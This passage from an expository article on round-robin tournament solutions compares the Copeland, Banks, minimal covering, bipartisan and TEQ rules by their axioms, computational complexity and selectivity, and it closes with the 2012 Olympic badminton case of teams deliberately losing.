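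The last three rules agree on the four-team table but can differ when there are more teams. The five-team table with E separates the uncovered set from the other two, and Seedig gives a six-team table that separates the minimal covering set from the bipartisan set. Five teams, P, Q, R, S and T, are in a circle, and each beats the next two. A sixth team, U, beats P and R and loses to the other three. The optimal lottery picks each team in the circle with probability one fifth. U wins only two times in five against it, so U is not in the bipartisan set. But U beats P, which beats Q, and R, which beats S and T, so no team covers U. The minimal covering set must contain the five teams in the bipartisan set, and those five alone are not externally stable, so it contains all six.

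Combining the two tables separates all the rules at once. In the five-team table, replace A with the six teams P to U, each of which has A's results against B, C, D and E. There are now ten teams:

| Rule | Four-team table | With E added | P to U | Ten teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top cycle | A, B, C, D | All five | All six | All ten |
| Uncovered set | A, B, C | A, B, C, D | All six | All but E |
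| Minimal covering set | A, B, C | A, B, C | All six | All but D and E |
| Bipartisan set | A, B, C | A, B, C | P, Q, R, S, T | All but D, E and U |

We can work out the last column from the two before it because the last three rules are composition-consistent. If several teams have identical results against everyone else, a composition-consistent rule first treats them as one team. If it selects that team, it applies the same rule within the group to choose among its members. Under these three rules, but not under the Copeland, Slater and Markov rules, A and B stay among the winners however many copies of C enter.

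A Copeland winner is always uncovered, but it can fall outside the minimal covering set. Seedig searched about ten million tables with up to ten teams and found the smallest table on which no Copeland winner belongs to the minimal covering set. This work was later published in *Bounds on the Disparity and Separation of Tournament Solutions* (2015). The table has eight teams, five of which make up both the minimal covering set and the bipartisan set. The team with the most wins is not one of the five. It won five matches, three against members of the set and two against the remaining teams, but one member beat both it and the three members it beat. A league that chose its winners by either rule would therefore sometimes exclude the team with the most wins.

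The Banks set, another rule that chooses from the uncovered set, has no fixed place in this order. *The Banks Set and the Bipartisan Set May Be Disjoint* (2023) gives a 36-team table where the two sets share no team. *The Minimal Covering Set in Large Tournaments* (2010) proves that in almost all large random tables the minimal covering set keeps every team, while the bipartisan set keeps about half.

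### Computing the minimal covering set

For twenty years nobody knew an efficient way to find the minimal covering set. Laslier wrote in 1997 that it was almost impossible to find by hand for ten or more teams. It is easy to check that a set is externally stable, but hard to tell whether a smaller one would suffice. Brandt explains that removing teams one at a time can fail because there may be no covering set between the full field and the minimal one. Building the set up from a single team is also hard because it is unclear which teams to add.

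Brandt and Fischer (2008), in *Computing the Minimal Covering Set*, solved the problem by starting from the bipartisan set, which linear programming can find and which always lies inside the set they want. Their algorithm then repeats three steps:

1. Test each outside team separately by adding it to the current set, and list the teams that no member of the set covers.
2. If the list is empty, stop.
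3. Otherwise, find the bipartisan set of the listed teams, using only the matches among them, and add it to the current set.

In the ten-team table, the algorithm starts with P, Q, R, S, T, B and C. B covers D and P covers E, but no member of the set covers U, so the algorithm adds U. It then tests D and E again. Members of the set still cover both, so the algorithm stops with eight teams.

The third step adds only the bipartisan set of the list, because some listed teams may not belong to the minimal covering set. Suppose a listed team j does not belong. Then some team i in the minimal covering set covers j. Team i cannot be in the current set, because then j would not be on the list. Nor can a member of the current set cover i, because that member would also cover j. So i must be on the list. Each listed team outside the minimal covering set is therefore covered by a listed team inside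 it, which makes the listed teams inside it an externally stable set within the list. The bipartisan set of the list lies inside every such set, so every team that the algorithm adds belongs to the minimal covering set.

When the algorithm stops, the current set is externally stable and lies inside the minimal covering set, so the two are equal. Each round adds at least one team, so there are at most n rounds, and each takes polynomial time. Brandt and Fischer also prove that a version of the method works when some matches are drawn. In that version, team A covers team B only if A beats B, A beats every team that B beats, and every team that beats A also beats B. A table with draws can have several optimal lotteries, so the algorithm starts from every team that appears in at least one of them.

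## Judging a team by those that beat it

A team drops out of the uncovered set only if a single opponent beat it and every team it beat. The Banks set, which Jeffrey Banks introduced in 1985, also excludes teams that several opponents collectively outclass. The tournament equilibrium set, or TEQ, also depends on how strong those opponents are. Both rules have short definitions, but deciding whether a given team wins can be much harder under them than under the four rules in the previous section.

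### The Banks set

To find a Banks winner, we start a chain with any team, then repeatedly add a team that has beaten every team already in the chain. When no team has beaten the whole chain, the last team in it is a Banks winner. The Banks set contains every team that can end a chain in this way.

In the four-team table, we can start a chain with D, add B, which beat D, and then add A, which beat both. C lost to B, so the chain ends and A is a Banks winner. If we start with C, we can add D and then B. A lost to C, so B is also a winner. If we start with A, we can add only C. B and D both lost to A, so C is a winner too. D beat only C, so it can only start a chain or come second after C. B beat both C and D, so it can be added next in either case, and no chain ends with D. The Banks set is A, B and C.

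A covered team is never a Banks winner, because the team that covers it has also beaten every team below it in any chain. But an uncovered team may not be a Banks winner either, as Brandt and colleagues show with a seven-team table. K beat L, L beat M, M beat K, and all three beat N. N beat X, Y and Z. X beat Y, Y beat Z, and Z beat X. The only other wins for X, Y and Z were X's over K, Y's over L and Z's over M.

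No team covers N, because N beat X, Y and Z, which beat K, L and M respectively. But a chain that ends with N can contain at most two of X, Y and Z, because those three beat one another in a cycle. K, L and M all beat N. K also beat Y and Z, L beat X and Z, and M beat X and Y, so one of them can always extend the chain. The Banks set is therefore K, L and M, while the uncovered set also includes N.

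### Strategic voting on an agenda

Banks was studying committees that vote on amendments. Under the amendment procedure, which is common in the Anglo-American tradition, voters choose between the first two options on an agenda, then between the winner and the third option, and so on. In an early round, voters who look ahead may vote against the option they prefer.

The three voters from the previous section rank the candidates A, B, D, C; B, D, C, A; and C, A, B, D. If the agenda is A, C, D, B and everyone votes sincerely, C defeats A, D defeats C, and B defeats D. But voters who look ahead know that if C wins the first vote, B will win the last, because B defeats both C and D. If A wins the first vote, A can defeat D and then B. The first vote is therefore in effect a choice between A and B. The third voter likes C best but prefers A to B, and so supports A against C, and A wins.

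We can find the strategic outcome by building a chain backwards from the last option on the agenda, adding each earlier option that defeats everything already in the chain. The last option added is the outcome. Here we start with B, pass over D and C, and add A. Every order of the agenda gives a Banks winner, and every Banks winner comes from some order, so the person who sets the agenda can choose any member of the Banks set but no others.

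### Finding a Banks winner and recognising one

Olivier Hudry pointed out in *A note on "Banks winners in tournaments are difficult to recognize"* (2004) that the same procedure finds a Banks winner in any table. We go through the teams once, in any order, and add each team that beat every team already in the chain. We never need to reconsider a team we passed over, because it lost to a team still in the chain. The work is at most proportional to the number of results.

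However, the winner we find depends on the order in which we consider the teams. In the four-team table, the order D, C, B, A makes A the champion, while the order A, B, C, D makes C the champion with one win. The procedure is therefore a poor way to choose a single champion.

Deciding whether a particular team is a Banks winner is NP-complete, which means the problem is NP-hard but anyone can quickly check a proof of a positive answer. The proof is a chain that ends with the team, where no other team beat every team in the chain. Gerhard Woeginger showed in 2003 that finding such a chain is hard. A later proof by Brandt and colleagues turns any 3-SAT formula into a table. The formula is a list of clauses like "p or q or not r", and the problem is to make every clause true at once. Each clause has three literals, which are variables or their negations.

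The table contains a target team and several groups of teams that lost to it. Each clause has a group of three teams, one per literal, and a group with a single separator team sits between consecutive clauses. Each group also has a blocker, which beat the target and every team in the other groups but lost to its own group. If a chain that ends with the target leaves out a whole group, that group's blocker has beaten the entire chain and can extend it. The chain must therefore contain at least one literal from every clause.

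The literals in the chain must also be consistent. If two clauses contain contradictory literals, such as p and "not p", the teams for those literals form a cycle with a separator between them. Every chain that ends with the target contains all the separators, so it cannot contain both literals. The target is therefore a Banks winner exactly when we can choose a literal from each clause without contradiction, that is, when the formula can be true. With m clauses, the table has only 6m − 1 teams.

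### Serious challengers

The political scientist Thomas Schwartz proposed the tournament equilibrium set (TEQ) in 1990. According to *The Tournament Equilibrium Set Is PSPACE-Complete, Even under Hereditary Uniqueness* (Dickey and Terzoglou, 2026), its guiding idea is that a loss to a weak opponent does less damage than a loss to a strong one, because the weak opponent is no rival for first place. This makes sense for an election but is less obvious in sport, where people often regard a loss to a weak team as the worse result.

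The definition has three parts:

- The serious challengers of a team are the teams that TEQ selects from its dominators, looking only at the matches among those dominators.
- A retentive set is a nonempty set of teams that contains all the serious challengers of each of its members.
- TEQ selects every team that belongs to a minimal retentive set, meaning one that contains no smaller retentive set.

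The definition is recursive but not circular. A team is never one of its own dominators, so each step applies TEQ to a smaller table. An undefeated team has no dominators, so it forms a retentive set by itself.

In the four-team table, every set of dominators contains a team that beat the rest of the set, so each team has one serious challenger:

| Team | Dominators | Serious challenger |
|---|---|---|
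| A | C | C |
| B | A | A |
| C | B, D | B |
| D | A, B | A |

A retentive set that contains A must contain C, and therefore B. By the same reasoning, one that contains B or C must contain all three. The set {A, B, C} is retentive because D is not a serious challenger to any team. A retentive set that contains D must also contain A, B and C, so it isn't minimal. TEQ therefore selects A, B and C.

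We can also draw an arrow from each serious challenger to the team it challenges. Here the arrows run from C to A, A to B, B to C and A to D. A set is retentive if no arrow enters it from outside. Gilbert Laffond, Jean-François Laslier and Michel Le Breton showed in 1993 that the minimal retentive sets are the graph's source components, which are the retentive sets where every team can reach every other by following arrows. The only source component here is the cycle of A, B and C.

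This graph can change when a team leaves the competition, even if the other results stay the same. B beat D but is not a serious challenger to D, because A beat both. If A withdrew, B would become D's serious challenger. We therefore have to recompute the graph for each smaller table.

We can also reach TEQ by repeating a process. Suppose we start by treating all of a team's dominators as serious challengers. The minimal retentive set is then the top cycle. In the next round, we use the top cycle to choose the serious challengers, which gives a new rule to use in the round after that. In the four-team table, the first round gives all four teams and the second gives A, B and C. Dickey and Terzoglou report that, for n teams, this process reaches TEQ in at most n/2 rounds, whichever rule we start with.

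### Schwartz's conjecture

Schwartz conjectured that every table has exactly one minimal retentive set. Later researchers proved that this is equivalent to TEQ being monotone, and also to TEQ having any one of several other desirable properties. TEQ therefore has either all of these properties or none, which Brandt (2012) described as "all or nothing" in *The Tale of the Tournament Equilibrium Set*. If the conjecture had been true, TEQ's winners would also have always belonged to the minimal covering set, and TEQ would have been the strictest rule that, for each winner it picks, also picks everyone it would choose from among the teams that beat that winner.

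The evidence for the conjecture looked strong. A computer check of 154 billion tables found no counterexample with fewer than 13 teams, and a search of billions of random tables with up to 50 teams found none either. Brandt and other researchers also produced several proofs, but they all turned out to be wrong.

In *A counterexample to a conjecture of Schwartz*, Brandt, Chudnovsky and colleagues (2011; journal version 2013) then disproved the conjecture. They used the Banks set, whose definition is not recursive, and Schwartz's result that every TEQ winner is a Banks winner.

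To prove that result, suppose TEQ selects a team i. If i is undefeated, it is a Banks winner. Otherwise, the minimal retentive set containing i also contains i's serious challengers. The set would not be retentive without i, so i must be a serious challenger of some other member j. This means that TEQ selects i from j's dominators. These dominators form a smaller table, so we can assume by induction that the result holds there. Some chain of j's dominators therefore ends with i, and no dominator of j beat the whole chain. If we put j at the start of this chain, any team that beat the longer chain would be a dominator of j that beat the original chain, and no such team exists. So i is a Banks winner in the full table.

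The counterexample starts from a table whose teams are split into two groups so that, for every chain within either group, some team in the table beat every team in the chain. It then combines two copies of this table. Each team in the second copy beats the teams from the same group in the first copy and loses to the first copy's other teams. Every team's serious challengers then come from its own copy. Each copy is therefore retentive, and since the copies share no teams, there are at least two minimal retentive sets.

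To see why, suppose that a serious challenger u of some team v came from the other copy. Since u is a Banks winner among v's dominators, it tops a chain of them, and we can enlarge this chain until no other dominator of v fits in it. The chain's members from u's copy all beat v, so they belong to a single group. Because u beat v and every other member of the chain, v and the members from v's copy also belong to a single group. With v at the bottom, those teams form a chain within that group, so some team x in v's copy beat all of them. Team x either beat all the members from u's copy or lost to all of them, so it fits into the chain just above or just below them. But x is a dominator of v, and we had enlarged the chain until no other dominator fit.

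The remaining step is to find a table with two such groups. Paul Erdős and Leo Moser had shown that if coin tosses decide the results among a large number of teams, there is a positive chance that all the chains are short, so tables with only short chains must exist. Brandt and colleagues take a first group of 32,768 teams in which no chain has more than 30 members. For each of these chains, the second group has one team that beat the chain's members and lost to the rest of the first group. No chain within the second group has more than 900 members.

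Every chain in the first group lost to the team created for it. A chain in the second group has at most 900 members, and each beat at most 30 teams in the first group. Together they beat at most 27,000 of that group's 32,768 teams, so some team in the first group beat them all. The counterexample has about 10¹³⁶ teams, more than the estimated 10⁸⁰ atoms in the universe. The proof also shows only that suitable results exist, without giving them. Brandt concluded in 2012 that the refutation would have no practical consequences unless a much smaller counterexample existed.

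Brandt and Seedig (2013) soon gave an example with 24 teams in *A tournament of order 24 with two disjoint TEQ-retentive sets*. The teams form two halves of 12, with the same pattern of results within each half. Each team lost to six teams in the other half, but when TEQ is applied to all the teams that beat it, the three selected are all from its own half. Both halves are minimal retentive sets, so TEQ selects all 24 teams.

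According to Brandt and colleagues, an exhaustive computer search led to this table by finding 12 teams and a thirteenth that TEQ does not select, even if all of the thirteenth team's results are reversed. The 24-team table has two halves of 12, and each team's results against the other half are the same as the thirteenth team's, either as they were or all reversed.

No counterexample has fewer than 15 teams, as Yang (2016) proved in *A Further Step Towards an Understanding of the Tournament Equilibrium Set*. Checking every table of 13 or 14 teams would take far too long, so Yang studied small minimal retentive sets instead. If a table of 14 teams had two minimal retentive sets, one of them would have at most seven members, and Yang showed that very few sets that small are possible. A minimal retentive set never has two or four members, and only 2 of the 12 different five-team tables and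 26 of the 456 seven-team tables can occur inside one. Nobody knows whether a counterexample with 15 to 23 teams exists.

The smaller counterexample has 24 teams, which is a realistic size for a league, but its results would be extremely unlikely among real teams of different strengths. Every team wins either 11 or 12 of its 23 matches, so a single win separates first place from last.

### How hard TEQ is to compute

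We can compute TEQ by following its definition, applying it to each team's dominators and then finding the source components. The recursion is at most n levels deep and each level stores only one graph of challengers, so this method needs only polynomial memory, but its running time can grow exponentially. Brandt, Felix Fischer, Paul Harrenstein and Maximilian Mair proved in 2008 that deciding whether TEQ selects a particular team is NP-hard.

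In November 2026, Dickey and Terzoglou proved that the problem is PSPACE-complete. Therefore, unless NP and PSPACE are equal, TEQ winners, unlike Banks winners, do not always have short proofs that anyone can check quickly. They state that AI did most of the research under their guidance. They used OpenAI's ChatGPT mainly to develop the construction and Anthropic's Claude mainly to check the proofs, and then checked both themselves.

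Their proof uses formulas with quantifiers, such as "for every value of p there is a value of q that makes these clauses true". Deciding whether such a formula is true is a standard PSPACE-complete problem. Dickey and Terzoglou turn the formula into a table in which TEQ selects a particular team, the output team, exactly when the formula is true. A formula with n variables and m clauses needs 8m + 6n − 2 teams.

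The construction controls paths in the graph of challengers. One team, the root, can reach every other team by following arrows, so it must belong to the only source component. TEQ therefore selects the output exactly when a path leads from the output back to the root.

Each literal in each clause has its own team. A variable is true if all its teams stay in the table and false if they are deleted. In a clause with no negations, the output team beats the literal teams, the literal teams beat two auxiliary teams, and both auxiliary teams beat the output team. If at least one literal team remains, these three groups form a cycle and TEQ selects the output team. If none remains, one auxiliary team beats every other team left, so TEQ does not select the output team. Similar groups handle clauses with negations, and extra teams connect the clauses so that TEQ selects a common output team only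 if every clause is true.

For each quantifier, TEQ has to be evaluated both with and without the variable's teams. Dickey and Terzoglou use a single copy of the table for both, because making two copies would double its size at every quantifier. They add six teams around the copy and call two of them readers. One reader loses to every team in the copy, so finding its serious challengers means applying TEQ to the whole copy. The other reader beats the variable's teams and loses to the rest, so its serious challengers depend on the copy without those teams. For "there is", the output has a path to the root through either reader, so one true case is enough. For "for every", the only path requires both cases to be true.

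Every pair of teams must have a result, and any result could create an unwanted path. To prevent this, the construction repeatedly uses two extra teams that make TEQ ignore part of a table, whatever the results in that part.

### One winner can be easy to find

Competing retentive sets do not cause the difficulty. In Dickey and Terzoglou's tables, every selection of teams has exactly one minimal retentive set and includes a team that loses to at most three others in the selection.

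Dickey and Terzoglou prove that if any team in a table has at most four dominators, the table has only one minimal retentive set. The main reason is that a minimal retentive set with more than one member contains at least two dominators of every team outside it. If two such sets existed and the team belonged to neither, each would contain exactly two of the team's four dominators. If the team belonged to one of the sets, the other would contain two or three of its dominators. Dickey and Terzoglou rule out both cases using what Yang calls captains. Team A is team B's captain if A beat B and all of B's other dominators.

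A team with at most four dominators also gives a fast way to find one TEQ winner. If the team has no dominators, it is the winner. If one of its dominators beat all the other dominators, that dominator is a TEQ winner. In the four-team table, D lost to A and B, and A beat B, so A is a TEQ winner even though D is not. In the remaining cases, the method checks which dominators are captains of one another in the whole table. The method takes a number of steps at most proportional to n².

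This covers every league of up to ten teams, because the average number of losses is then at most 4.5 and so at least one team must have lost four or fewer. In a larger league, it works whenever the leading team has lost no more than four matches. Finding all the winners can still be hard. If every group of teams includes one that lost to at most one other team in the group, finding all the TEQ winners takes about n² steps, but the problem is NP-hard when the limit is two. Whether one TEQ winner can be found quickly in every table is still an open question.

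## Comparing the rules

In a group of four teams, the nine main rules from the last three sections disagree on only one pattern of results. If a team is undefeated, every rule returns that team. If three teams form a cycle and all beat the fourth, every rule returns those three. The only other pattern is the one in the four-team table, where the Slater and Markov rules return A, the Copeland rule returns A and B, the top cycle returns all four teams, and the other five rules return A, B and C. That pattern accounts for 24 of the 64 possible tables, and the rules can differ in many more ways in larger groups. Researchers therefore compare them by axioms, which state how the winners may change when the table changes.

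### What the axioms demand

Monotonicity requires a winner to stay a winner if one of its losses becomes a win. Only the tournament equilibrium set (TEQ) fails it.

Independence of losers requires that the result of a match between two teams outside the winning set not affect that set. The Copeland, Slater and Markov rules all fail it on the four-team table. C and D are losers under all three, and D beat C. If C had won that match, A, B and C would have formed a cycle above D, and all three rules would have returned A, B and C.

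The uncovered set and the Banks set need a larger example. Suppose there are six teams with these results:

- F beats G and V.
- G beats H, J, V and W.
- H beats F and V.
- J beats F, H and W.
- V beats J and W.
- W beats F and H.

G covers V and J covers W, so neither V nor W is a winner under either rule, while H is a winner under both. If W had beaten V, W would have covered H, so H would no longer have been a winner because of a match between two non-winners.

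A stable rule meets two conditions. If some of the losers withdraw and the organisers delete their matches, the winners stay the same. If the rule picks the same winners from each of two overlapping groups of teams, it also picks those winners from the two groups combined.

The Copeland, Slater and Markov rules fail the first part. If D, a losing team, withdraws from the four-team table, A, B and C are left in a cycle, and C, which had also lost, becomes a joint winner. The uncovered set and the Banks set fail both parts on the five-team table where E beats B and loses to everyone else. They select A, B and C from both the group A, B, C, D and the group A, B, C, E, but select A, B, C and D from all five teams.

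The bipartisan set is stable because of the lottery that defines it. If two groups of teams have the same bipartisan set, they also have the same optimal lottery, because only one lottery is optimal among the winners alone. No team in either group averages more than zero against that lottery, so it is also optimal for the combined group. Conversely, an optimal lottery stays optimal when teams it never picks withdraw.

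Any stable rule is also independent of losers. Suppose V and W are both losers. By the first part of stability, removing either one from the table leaves the winners the same. Neither of the two smaller tables includes the match between V and W, so reversing its result changes neither table. By the second part, the winners from the full table don't change either.

### How a second team can change the winner

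A composition-consistent rule treats a group of teams as a single team if they have identical results against every team outside the group. If the group wins, the rule then chooses among its members. Adding copies of a team therefore neither helps nor harms any team outside the group.

The Copeland rule fails composition consistency on the four-team table, as Brandt and colleagues point out in *Tournament Solutions*. B and D both lost to A and both beat C, so we can group them and treat them as one team. A then beats the group, the group beats C, and C beats A. A composition-consistent rule must choose all three parts of this cycle, and within the group it must choose B, which beat D. The winners should therefore be A, B and C, but the Copeland rule leaves out C. Without D, each of the other three teams would have one win. Adding D gives A and B a second win each and C a second loss.

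Now suppose B's club enters a third team, which also loses to A and beats C. A has three wins and C has one. If the club's three teams beat one another in a cycle, each has two wins and A is the only Copeland winner. If B beats both of its clubmates, B has three wins and shares first place with A. The club's internal matches therefore decide whether any of its teams is a Copeland winner, which would give the teams an obvious reason to fix those matches.

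A weaker version of the axiom rules out this second problem. It allows matches inside a group to affect which of its members win, but not whether any member wins or which players outside the group win. The Slater rule and the top cycle satisfy it, while the Copeland and Markov rules do not.

### The rules side by side

The table combines results from Brandt and colleagues, the examples above, and later findings by Lampis on the Slater rule and by Dickey and Terzoglou on TEQ. The last column shows how hard it is to decide whether a particular team is a winner.

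| Rule | Monotone | Independent of losers | Stable | Composition-consistent | Always chooses from | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copeland | Yes | No | No | No | Uncovered set | Polynomial (linear) |
| Slater | Yes | No | No | Weak version | Uncovered set | NP-hard (Θ₂ᵖ-complete) |
| Markov | Yes | No | No | No | Uncovered set | Polynomial |
| Top cycle | Yes | Yes | Yes | Weak version | All teams | Polynomial (linear) |
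| Uncovered set | Yes | No | No | Yes | Top cycle | Polynomial |
| Banks set | Yes | No | No | Yes | Uncovered set | NP-complete |
| Minimal covering set | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Uncovered set | Polynomial |
| Bipartisan set | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Minimal covering set | Polynomial |
| TEQ | No | No | No | Yes | Banks set | PSPACE-complete |

The Copeland rule and the Banks set both choose winners from the uncovered set. Seedig reports that they can have no winner in common when there are 13 teams, but not when there are fewer. The Banks set and the minimal covering set always share at least one team, although neither always contains the other.

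### The case for the bipartisan set

Only the minimal covering set and the bipartisan set satisfy all four axioms, and both take polynomial time to compute. The bipartisan set is the stricter of the two. In *On the Structure of Stable Tournament Solutions*, Brandt and colleagues prove that no stable rule returns fewer winners on average over all possible tables of any given size.

Their proof compares two tables that are identical except that all the results of one team, i, are reversed. It shows that a stable rule must choose i in at least one of them. Suppose it chose i in neither. Take two copies, X and Y, of the other teams, and arrange the matches between the copies so that each team's results against the other copy are the same as i's results in one of the two tables. (The 24-team counterexample to Schwartz's conjecture has this form.) If we add any single team from Y to X, the rule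 does not choose that team, so by the first part of stability the winners are the same as for X alone. By the second part, they are still the same when we add all of Y. All the winners therefore come from X. But the same argument with the copies swapped shows that they all come from Y, which is impossible.

We can pair every possible table with the one that reverses i's results. A stable rule chooses i in at least one table of each pair, so it chooses i in at least half of all tables. This is true of every team, so a stable rule chooses at least half the teams on average.

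The bipartisan set contains team i in exactly one table of each pair, because Laslier's test for membership compares i with the optimal lottery for the other teams, and reversing i's results reverses the outcome. In the four-team table, C is in the bipartisan set, but if we reverse C's results, A becomes undefeated and C drops out. The Copeland rule chooses C in neither table. The top cycle contains D both before and after we reverse D's results, and cases like this are why it contains more than half the teams on average.

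Brandt and colleagues also show that the bipartisan set is the only rule that reaches this limit and is stable, monotone, composition-consistent and regular. A regular rule selects every team when all teams have the same number of wins.

The bipartisan set is also related to counting wins. Brandt shows that it is the stable counterpart of the Copeland rule if we can replace teams with groups of copies. In Seedig's eight-team example, we can replace each of the seven winners with as many copies as its weight in the optimal lottery. If every copy beats half of the other copies in its group, we get 23 teams with 11 wins each. The eighth team would lose to more than half of them.

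Stability also helps protect elections against strategic voting. Brandt and colleagues report in *Tournament Solutions* that under a monotone and stable rule, a voter who does not know how ties will be broken can never be sure of gaining by misreporting a ranking. The uncovered set offers the same protection, but the Copeland, Slater and Markov rules do not.

### Objections to the bipartisan set

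A rule that always returns every team satisfies all four axioms, so the axioms alone do not favour the bipartisan set. The characterisation depends on selectivity, which is an average over all possible tables, including many that real competitions would hardly ever produce. It also uses regularity, which Brandt and colleagues admit is less intuitively appealing than the other conditions and suspect may be unnecessary. In a computer search of tables with up to seven teams, the bipartisan set was the only stable and monotone rule that chose every team in exactly one table of each pair.

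One objection to stability in a league is that, like Rubinstein's independence axiom, it prevents matches between losers from affecting the outcome, even though those results show how strong the leaders' opponents were. The bipartisan set can also exclude the team with the most wins.

*The Banks Set and the Bipartisan Set May Be Disjoint* gives a 36-team table in which the two sets share no team. The bipartisan set consists of nine teams with equal probabilities, and the Banks set consists of the other 27. The nine teams contain 27 chains of four that none of the nine can extend. To keep all nine out of the Banks set, an outside team must extend each chain by beating all four of its members. Each outside team beat at most four of the nine, so it can extend only one chain, and the construction needs 27 outside teams. If the teams were options before a committee that votes strategically on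 amendments, no agenda order could lead to a member of the bipartisan set. TEQ always chooses from the Banks set, so it also shares no winner with the bipartisan set here.

It is also unclear how much a failed axiom matters in practice. Brandt, Harrenstein and Seedig studied the minimal extending set, which refines the Banks set as the minimal covering set refines the uncovered set. They proved that it fails most of the usual axioms, but they knew of no specific table where it fails them, and they concluded that this casts doubt on the axiomatic method. Similarly, TEQ satisfies all four axioms in any competition with up to 14 teams. For a large league, the difficulty of computing TEQ is probably a better reason to avoid it than the axioms it fails.

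### How many winners each rule returns

If every match is a coin toss, the chance that the top cycle, the uncovered set, the Banks set and the minimal covering set contain every team approaches one as the number of teams grows. Suksompong gives a short proof for the uncovered set. Team x can reach team y through a third team z if x beat z and z beat y, which has a probability of one quarter. With n teams, the chance that x cannot reach y through any third team is (3/4)ⁿ⁻². Team y covers x only if this happens and x also lost to y. Summing over all pairs, the chance that any team is covered is at most n(n − 1)/2 × (3/4)ⁿ⁻². For 50 teams, this is about 0.12%, so the uncovered set almost always contains every team.

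For the bipartisan set, Seedig cites an exact formula by David Fisher and Robert Reeves. The probability of k winners among n teams is the number of ways to choose k teams from n, divided by 2ⁿ⁻¹, if k is odd, and zero if k is even. With four teams, there is one winner half the time and three winners the other half. With 20 teams, the average is ten, and the number is between 7 and 13 in about 94% of tables. The bipartisan set is therefore more selective than the other stable rules, but it still usually leaves too many winners to be of much use to a league.

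Real teams are not equally strong, so Saile and Suksompong (2018), in *Robust Bounds on Choosing from Large Tournaments*, asked how rare upsets must be before these rules remove anyone. In the simplest model, the teams have a fixed order of strength and the weaker team wins each match with probability p. For the top cycle to contain everyone, the strongest team must lose at least once and the weakest must win at least once. If p = c/n, where n is the number of teams, the chance that it contains everyone approaches (1 − e⁻ᶜ)² as n grows. With 20 teams and an upset in one match out of ten, c is 2 and the formula gives about 75%, so the top cycle usually removes no one.

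The uncovered set starts to remove teams when upsets are still fairly common. Saile and Suksompong prove that in a large field it almost certainly keeps everyone if p is above √2 × √(log n/n), where log is the natural logarithm, and almost certainly removes someone if p is below 0.6 × √(log n/n). For 100 teams, these limits are about 30% and 13%. In their simulations, which used 10,000 tables for each of several field sizes, the uncovered set almost never removed anyone from a field of 100 when p was 30%. Their proof that the rules keep everyone also holds when each match has its own probability, as long as no team's chance is too small, so a weak team can be the favourite against a particular strong team.

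Elections usually produce much smaller winning sets. *On the Discriminative Power of Tournament Solutions* (Brandt and Seedig, 2016) contrasts the coin-toss results with studies of real preferences. Seedig's thesis gives details of simulated elections with 51 voters and up to 30 candidates, averaged over 100 runs. In some models the voters' rankings were completely random, while in others voters copied one another, varied around a common ranking or preferred the candidates closest to them on a map. Whenever each voter had a consistent ranking and there were at least ten candidates, every rule except the top cycle removed at least three quarters of the candidates on average.

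The Markov rule was the most selective and almost always returned a single winner. The Copeland and Slater rules came next, followed by the bipartisan set, then the minimal covering set and TEQ, and then the uncovered set and the Banks set. Apart from the top cycle, the rules were similar enough that Seedig recommends choosing between them by their axioms rather than their selectivity. This weakens the argument for preferring the bipartisan set to the minimal covering set, since the two satisfy the same four axioms and differ mainly in selectivity.

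Seedig also examined 354 tables from PrefLib, a public library of preference data. All but nine had a Condorcet winner. In those nine, the uncovered set never had more than four members, even with 242 candidates.

The difference arises mainly because coin tosses are independent, while majority preferences are not. A voter who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C, which makes cycles less likely. Three coin tosses produce a cycle a quarter of the time, but a large electorate with random rankings produces one about 9% of the time. In real elections, cycles are even rarer because voters tend to agree about which candidates are good.

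Sports results are probably somewhere between the two. Differences in strength make some results predictable, but a league has no voters with consistent rankings to connect one match with another. In the closest of Seedig's models, each voter compares each pair of candidates separately and picks the better one 55% of the time. With 51 voters, the better candidate wins about 76% of the majority comparisons, much like a league where the weaker team wins about one match in four. Seedig found that this model behaved like the coin-toss model, with the bipartisan set keeping a little under half of the field. The small winning sets in the election data are therefore weak evidence that a league's would be small too. If a rule returns too many teams, Brill, Schmidt-Kraepelin and Suksompong (2020), in *Margin of Victory in Tournaments*, suggest favouring the winners whose removal would require changing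 the most results.

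## When one team gains by losing

If a round-robin awards a single prize by a monotone rule, no team has a reason to lose, whatever happens in the other matches. *Winning by Losing* (Dagaev and Sonin, 2013) extends this result to a league with several equal prizes, such as places in an international competition. A team that throws a match gives up a win and hands it to a rival, so it cannot move up the table by losing.

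This reasoning assumes that the other results stay the same. Krumer, Megidish and Sela study four equally strong players who compete for two identical prizes and whose effort in each match reduces their payoff, win or lose. A player may do better overall by losing in the second round, depending on the first-round results. Csató (2022), in *Mitigating the risk of tanking in multi-stage tournaments*, notes that this problem does not arise when there is only one prize.

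A pure knockout is also safe, because a loss eliminates the team. *The “no justice in the universe” phenomenon* (2018) points out that a team may rest its best players and accept a higher risk of going out early, but it never wants to lose. A team can gain by losing when a group table affects a later stage or another competition, because the team then cares about more than its own position in the table.

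### Finishing second on purpose

Many competitions begin with round-robin groups and continue with a knockout between the top two teams from each group. Suppose that in one group of four, A and B have each beaten C and D but have yet to play each other. Both have qualified, so their match decides only who finishes first. In the other group, X is the strongest team in the competition but lost to W, so W finished first and X second. Each group winner plays the other group's runner-up in the semi-finals. The winner of the match between A and B will therefore play X, and the loser will play W.

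Suppose A and B are equally strong, and each has a 60% chance of beating W and a 20% chance of beating X. If A finishes first, it has to beat X and then either B or W to win the title, and its chance is 0.2 × (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.6) = 10.8%. If it finishes second, it has to beat W and then either X or B, and its chance is 0.6 × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 15.6%. B faces the same choice, so both teams want to lose.

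Pairing the two group winners in one semi-final would remove the motive to lose here, but it would create one whenever the favourite won its group, which is more common. Choosing between the two pairings by coin toss would make first and second place equally good, so A and B would have no reason either to lose or to win.

The women's badminton doubles at the 2012 Olympics followed the same pattern. Sixteen pairs played in four groups of four, and the top two in each group entered a knockout with a predetermined draw. In group D, a Danish pair beat one of the favourites, a Chinese pair, who finished second as a result. Another Chinese pair and a South Korean pair, both already through, then met in the last match of group A. According to Radiolab (2016), the winner would face the strong Chinese pair and the loser the much easier Danish one. Both sides tried to lose by repeatedly serving into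 the net, and no rally lasted more than four shots.

The Chinese pair lost and finished second, so they were due to play the winner of group C in the quarter-finals. The last two pairs to play in group C, from South Korea and Indonesia, then tried to lose as well. The Badminton World Federation charged all four pairs with "not using one's best efforts to win a match" and disqualified them. For the 2016 Games, the organisers drew lots to decide which group winner each runner-up would play. But a group winner could still draw a favourite that had finished second, while another runner-up could not meet that favourite in the quarter-finals.

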